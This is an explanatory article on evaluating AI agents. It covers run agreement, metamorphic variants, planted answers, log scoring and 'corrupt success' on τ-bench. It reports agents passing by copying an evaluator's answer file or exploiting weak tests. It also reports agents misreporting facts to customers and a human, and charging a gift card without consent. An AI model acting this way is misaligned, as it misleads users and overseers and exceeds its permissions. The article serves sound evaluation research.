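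An edited file can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so random errors should rarely match. But a misread request leads to much the same wrong edit each time, and such repeated errors may be a growing share of the remaining errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers matched when the same models ran with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. The benchmarks tested answers to questions, and no comparable measurement exists for edits to structured files.

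Refining the agreement score will not find errors that repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested several automatic error detectors. On errors that varied between samples, the best detector ranked a wrong answer below a right one about 90% of the time. On errors that the model repeated, the best detector that needs no training did no better than guessing. Repeated errors aren't rare either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) sorted 94 questions by how an agent answered them over ten runs. The agent was right at least 80% of the time on 62 questions. On 21 of the other 32, it was nearly always wrong and gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs.

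### What agreement is worth without a checker

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If a request has only one correct outcome, the number of correct runs can't exceed the size of the largest group that produced the same file. For example, if ten runs produce three different files, in groups of six, three and one, at most six runs can be right, and all ten could be wrong.

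If a request has several correct outcomes, even the upper limit doesn't hold, as with the two practitioner-approved ways of rotating a wall. Disagreement can then indicate a vague request. In Yagubyan's study, the overlap of arguments was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks and 0.72 on the others. When runs differ, it helps to reread the request before concluding that the agent is at fault.

Agreement can also help decide which edits to review first. In Mehta's question-answering study, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8%. The rule withheld answers to 38% of the questions, and the figures imply that about 71% of those answers were right. It still accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule raised accuracy by only about one point. Sonnet's 12% error rate on accepted answers would be too high for accepting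 edits to a ledger without review.

Agreement works less well for correcting edits. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points in the same study, because a vote can't fix an error that most runs share. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) defines the gain from replacing doubtful answers as the share of tasks on which a wrong answer becomes right, minus the share on which a right answer becomes wrong. Even if a score identifies every error, accuracy doesn't improve when the replacements are also wrong. In one of Sethi's tests, agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones 99% of the time, but acting on it took 4.3 times as many model calls as a single attempt and changed no outcomes.

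A second model's errors are only partly independent of the first's. There were 19 tasks that GPT-5 always submitted but never passed, and the published overlap implies that Llama 4 did the same on 17 of them. Llama 4 failed this way on so many tasks that chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

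How much agreement between runs adds depends on which checks the user already has. If programs can check everything except intent, as they can for the rename, agreement is needed only to judge whether the agent understood the request. It is weak evidence of that, because a misunderstanding is the kind of error most likely to repeat across runs.

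## Right results reached the wrong way

Runs that agree and pass every check can still depend on a method that will fail on the next file.

### Success that is accidental on every run

An agent can pass a test because its default value happens to match the request. Suppose the request is to add a field `colour` of type text, and the agent gives every new field the type text, whatever the user asks for. It will pass this test however many times the test is run, but would fail if the request were for a whole-number field.

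A weak test has the same effect. If the test for the rename checks only the definition and OrderLine's reference, an agent that always misses StockCount will always pass. The agent may also have access to the answer, for example because the evaluator left the target file in a folder it can open. Copying that file gives a perfect result but doesn't show how the agent would edit a file that has no prepared answer.

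The method itself can also be wrong, like the blind text replacement that turns `postcode` into `postsku`. A slightly more careful agent avoids that error by replacing only the whole word `code`. Now suppose the shop introduces vouchers, and the file gains a type with a field of the same name:

```
42   field code : text           (in Voucher, a definition)
45   voucher -> Voucher.code     (in Refund, a reference)
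```

The whole-word replacement changes both of these lines to `sku`. The file still opens and every reference still points to an existing field, so only the preservation check fails.

The table compares four methods on the original file and three variants of it.

| Method | Original | `postcode` added | Voucher added after Product | Voucher added before Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the letters "code" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
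| Replace the whole word `code` | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Replace `Product.code` and the first `field code` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Find Product's field and follow its references | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All four methods would score 100% on the original file, no matter how many times they were run. Each variant exposes only the methods that depend on the feature it changes, so the choice of variants matters more than their number.

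### What should change and what should stay the same

For every variation, the evaluator has to decide in advance how the correct result relates to the original one.

| Variation | Example for the rename | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | "Products should have a `sku` where they now have a `code`" | The same file |
| Reorder the file | StockCount comes before OrderLine | The same three changes, on different lines |
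| Rename another element | Product is called Article, in both file and request | The same three changes, with references to Article |
| Change the requested value | The new name is `item_no` | The same three lines, with the new name |
| Change the target | The request is to rename Voucher's `code` | Different lines change, and Product stays as it is |
| Add a similar decoy | Voucher has its own `code` | The same three changes, with Voucher untouched |

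Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It can work without a target file, because the evaluator only has to compare the two edited files. But two wrong files can have the expected relation. An agent that always misses StockCount will miss it after a rewording too, so if there is a checker, it's better to run it on each version.

A good set of variations includes some that should change the result. An agent that ignores the requested name and always writes `sku` passes every rewording and reordering, and fails only when the requested name changes to `item_no`.

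A failure on one variant doesn't prove that the variation caused it. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on both versions, it will pass the original and fail the variant in 16% of single comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). The evaluator therefore has to run both versions repeatedly and compare the success rates. The variation must also leave the task equally clear. Renaming Product to T1 removes a clue that a person would also use, so a lower score on that file could just mean the task has become harder.

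### Rewording requests: ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 invented tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. A program checks the final state of the simulated system, so the agent may take any steps that leave Bob with a confirmed seat on that flight.

Each request came in three versions. The light variation used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of conditions. The medium variation also used paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Two models attempted every version twice with each of two surrounding programs, both under normal conditions and with tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete data. Each model had 480 runs, 160 for each version of the wording.

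Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.88% of runs with the original wording and 88.12% with the medium variation. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95.0% to 88.75%. Most of the drop came with the light variation, which suggests that even small changes of wording matter.

For Gemini, these percentages correspond to 155 and 141 passes out of 160, a difference of 14 runs. Each task contributed eight runs, so two tasks that failed every time after rewording could explain the drop. Twenty artificial tasks also can't support Gupta's general rule that readers should expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Gupta doesn't break down the results by type of variation, so a failure to ignore an irrelevant detail counts the same as a failure to recognise a synonym.

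Both models are old, but Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness in the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Rewriting the file around the edit

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, kept the request the same and varied the code. They took 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the similar benchmark SWE-bench Pro and rewrote each project without changing what it does. Some of their 14 rewriting rules resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or renaming a local variable. Two others add decoys. One adds an unused method with a name taken from the bug report, so an agent that searches for that name also finds dead code.

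For each variant, a program draws three rules at random and applies them at 70% of the eligible places in each selected file. The selected files always include those that the known repair changes. The researchers limited the decoys to ten files per name because, without a limit, the agents often noticed the strange code and restored the original project.

A rewriting rule that accidentally changed the program's behaviour would invalidate the comparison. The researchers applied each rule everywhere it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed. They also kept a variant only if the issue's tests gave the same results on it as on the original code. These checks can miss a change in behaviour that no test covers.

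The evaluation covered 16 combinations of four models, two surrounding programs and two benchmarks. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on the variants, and the fall was statistically significant in six combinations. If the tests used the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The agents also took up to 9.9% more steps on the variants, and their token costs were up to 23.0% higher, even where success rates hardly changed.

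So most of these agents' successes didn't depend on how the surrounding code was written. But the losses were concentrated in a few issues, where they were larger than the average loss. The ranking of the models also changed with the set-up. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models with the program mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and the most affected with OpenCode. A team therefore has to test the combination of model and set-up it uses to know how much its own agent is affected.

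The random variants give a lower bound on the possible damage, since picking the worst variant for each agent would cause larger losses. The same approach can help detect memorisation. The issues in SWE-bench and their repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changes how a project looks to the agent while keeping the task, the program's behaviour and the scoring fixed, which removes the surface features that a model might recognise.

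### Does success follow a supplied answer?

If an agent could have found the answer during a run, the log may show that it opened the source, but not whether it needed the source. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this by planting answers, running each of 135 HotpotQA questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent could search only the normal sources. In the second, one source also contained a sentence with the correct answer. In the third, that sentence instead gave a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

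The wrong answer is a necessary control. Supplying the correct answer might raise the score because the extra sentence draws the agent's attention to the right document. If the agent relies on the supplied value, its score should be much lower when that value is wrong.

Each percentage below comes from 540 runs, because the agents reached the sources through four different interfaces.

| Model | No answer supplied | Correct answer supplied | Wrong answer supplied | Correct minus wrong |
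|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

Scores were higher when the supplied answer was correct than when it was wrong. The difference in the last column combines the gain from a correct answer with the loss from a wrong one, and the first column helps to separate them. For Llama, the correct answer raised the score by 18 points and the wrong one lowered it by 8.

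Leaked answers can also distort a comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points without supplied answers, but trailed it by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error, when correct answers were available.

Searching logs for leaked answers isn't enough. In a further test, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, one linking the question to a code word and the other linking the code word to the answer. Correct values still beat wrong ones by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model, but a detector that looked for both the question and the answer in a single source stopped working. When one source contained everything, the detector ranked successes that used the planted answer above independent ones more than 92% of the time. With the answer split, it did so only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen, below the 50% expected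 from guessing.

The models are small and old, the questions were selected in a way that favours short answers, and the researchers planted the answers, so the results don't show how often agents find leaked answers in practice. The same design would work for editing, though. For the rename, an evaluator could leave a note in the project that lists the lines to change. One version would correctly list 4, 17 and 29, and the other would leave out 29. An agent that traces the references updates line 29 in both cases, while one that relies on the note misses it in the second. Whether relying on a note is a fault depends on the job, since a real user may well want the agent to read the project's documentation.

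### Scoring the log of a run

The log is more useful when the concern is how the agent worked rather than where it found the answer. Sahoo and colleagues compared the logs of passing runs with other passing runs on the same task. Their program, AgentLens, labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges several other passing runs into a branching map of known solutions and gives the run a score out of 100:

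score = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages reached + 0.12 × order of stages + 0.10 × step alignment + 0.10 × outcome.

Coverage and step alignment measure how many of the map's steps the run took, and step alignment also considers their order. The two stage measures make the same kind of comparison for the four types of work. Coherence depends only on the run itself:

coherence = forward moves / (forward + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions).

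Going from implementation to verification is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backward one. A run with twelve transitions, made up of six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries, scores 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5.

A passing run that scores below 47 counts as a lucky pass. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 were lucky, and the rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A second program sorted the lucky passes into five groups.

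| Group | Lucky passes | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts until one works |
| Incomplete | 41 | A partial repair that the tests accept |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A quick edit with no test afterwards |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sound solution unlike the others |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long searching without a clear aim |

Only the incomplete repairs are clearly suspect as results. The researchers describe the 15 divergent solutions as valid, and these score badly because 65 of the 100 points depend on resemblance to other passing runs. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate from 10.7% to 9.4%. A run can also be wasteful without being lucky. On one Django task, GPT-4.1 made the correct one-line change in its sixth step and confirmed it with tests in step 43, then kept exploring until step 100. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

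One task, involving the Python web request library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the paper, one GPT-5.3-Codex run passed after writing only a script to reproduce the bug, and one GPT-4.1 run passed without any edit. Either the logs are incomplete or the task's tests accept the unrepaired code. If the tests are at fault, running them on the untouched project would have been a simpler way to find out.

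Sahoo and colleagues validated the labels and the score separately. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.933), and the automatic labels matched their consensus 93.8% of the time. The researchers tested the score using a version with different weights and no points for the outcome. A randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. Simply comparing each run with the most similar passing run did slightly better, at about 80%.

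These checks show that the labels are reliable and that the score is somewhat related to success, but not that a lucky pass is more likely than other passes to fail when the agent tries again.

### "Corrupt success" in customer service

A log can also show whether an agent broke a rule on the way to the right result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A judge, GPT-5, then read each conversation together with the company's policy and the expected solution, and decided whether the agent had

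- followed the policy,
- described the policy accurately,
- done what it said it had done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes,
- answered the customer's questions.

A run keeps its success only if it meets all six conditions. The table shows the results before and after this stricter rule.

| Domain and model | Success rate | With all six conditions | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six conditions |
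|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one condition, depending on the model and domain. On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi under the benchmark's own scoring but lost to it under the stricter rule.

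The judge's accuracy matters because a single falsely reported fault cancels a success. The researchers checked reports of unnecessary or forbidden actions by comparing the agent's actions with the expected ones, which confirmed about 90% of the reports. They checked 150 other reports by hand and confirmed 89%. They also read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 94–95% of them.

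The judge's false flags explain little of the fall in GPT-5's airline results. The judge flagged 32 of GPT-5's 120 successes, and two of those flags were wrong. If it wrongly flags about 2% of clean successes, four clean runs still have about a 91% chance of all going unflagged, yet pass^4 fell by more than half. The researchers checked only the violations that the judge reported and did not measure how many it missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

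In many of these cases, the result was wrong in a way the benchmark didn't check. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member when handing the case to a human. The database was unchanged, as it should have been, so the run passed. In another, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. Checking the agent's messages as well as the database could have caught both errors without examining how the agent worked.

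The benchmark caused some of the accidental successes. In one conversation, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered to book a new flight instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also contained the signal to end the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The run passed because the expected result was an unchanged database. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed.

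### Should evaluators judge the route or only the result?

On one view, evaluators should judge only the results, provided the tasks are varied enough, because a wrong method will eventually produce a wrong file. Judging the method risks penalising good solutions that nobody anticipated. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks for this reason. The AgentLens data support the concern. The researchers estimate that about 53% of passing runs were coherent but took an unusual route, and scoring runs only by their resemblance to other runs would have penalised them.

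Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a τ²-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The benchmark recorded a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. This example is often relevant to the dispute but doesn't clearly support either side, because the benchmark failed the agent on its result. Both Anthropic and Google accept some evidence from logs. Anthropic recommends adding it once outcome tests exist, and Google suggests judging flexibly whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

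The opposing view is that a disorderly or rule-breaking run is a warning of later failure, even if its result is right. Lee's comparison of successful and failed runs is the most careful evidence that how an agent works is linked to whether it succeeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the usual set of tools was 0.060 higher in the successful runs, which corresponds to about 5 percentage points in the chance of success. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%.

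Nobody has tested that restart rule. The link is also weak, since the successful runs were closer to the usual tools in only 60% of the comparisons. Because the gap appears late, agents could be trying unusual tools as a result of already being in trouble. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor might explain both the unusual tools and the failures.

More importantly, Lee's study and the AgentLens validation both relate a run's route to the result of that same run. The disputed claim is that untidy passing runs come from agents that will fail next time. Comparing models gives little support for it. Only 4.1% of GPT-4o's passes were lucky, but it had the lowest success rate of the eight models, 34.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 77.3% of runs, and 18.7% of its passes were lucky.

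A direct test would take lucky and orderly passes by the same model on the same task, run the task again with variations, and compare how often each group fails. Existing data may allow part of this test, because AgentLens averages nearly five runs per model-task pair. Until someone runs the test, a low process score isn't evidence that an agent is unreliable.

The dispute doesn't arise when the task includes requirements for how the work is done. In the conversation about the 11 p.m. flight, the customer asked Kimi to use a travel certificate. The system rejected it, and Kimi charged the customer's gift card without asking. The final booking matched the expected one, but a company that requires consent before using a payment method would still count this as a failure. An evaluator of ledger edits might similarly require approval before each posting.

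For other jobs, the number of test files needed depends on how rarely the method fails. If a method fails on 1% of files, an evaluator needs to test 299 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An agent that replaces the whole word `code` might well fail that rarely, because few data models would use that name in another type.

The log of a single run could show the replacement command, and from that the evaluator could work out which variant to try. The command alone wouldn't prove that the method was wrong, because the agent may first have searched the file and confirmed that only Product had such a field. If the evaluator adds Voucher to the file, a failure that might occur once in a hundred files will occur every time the agent skips that search.
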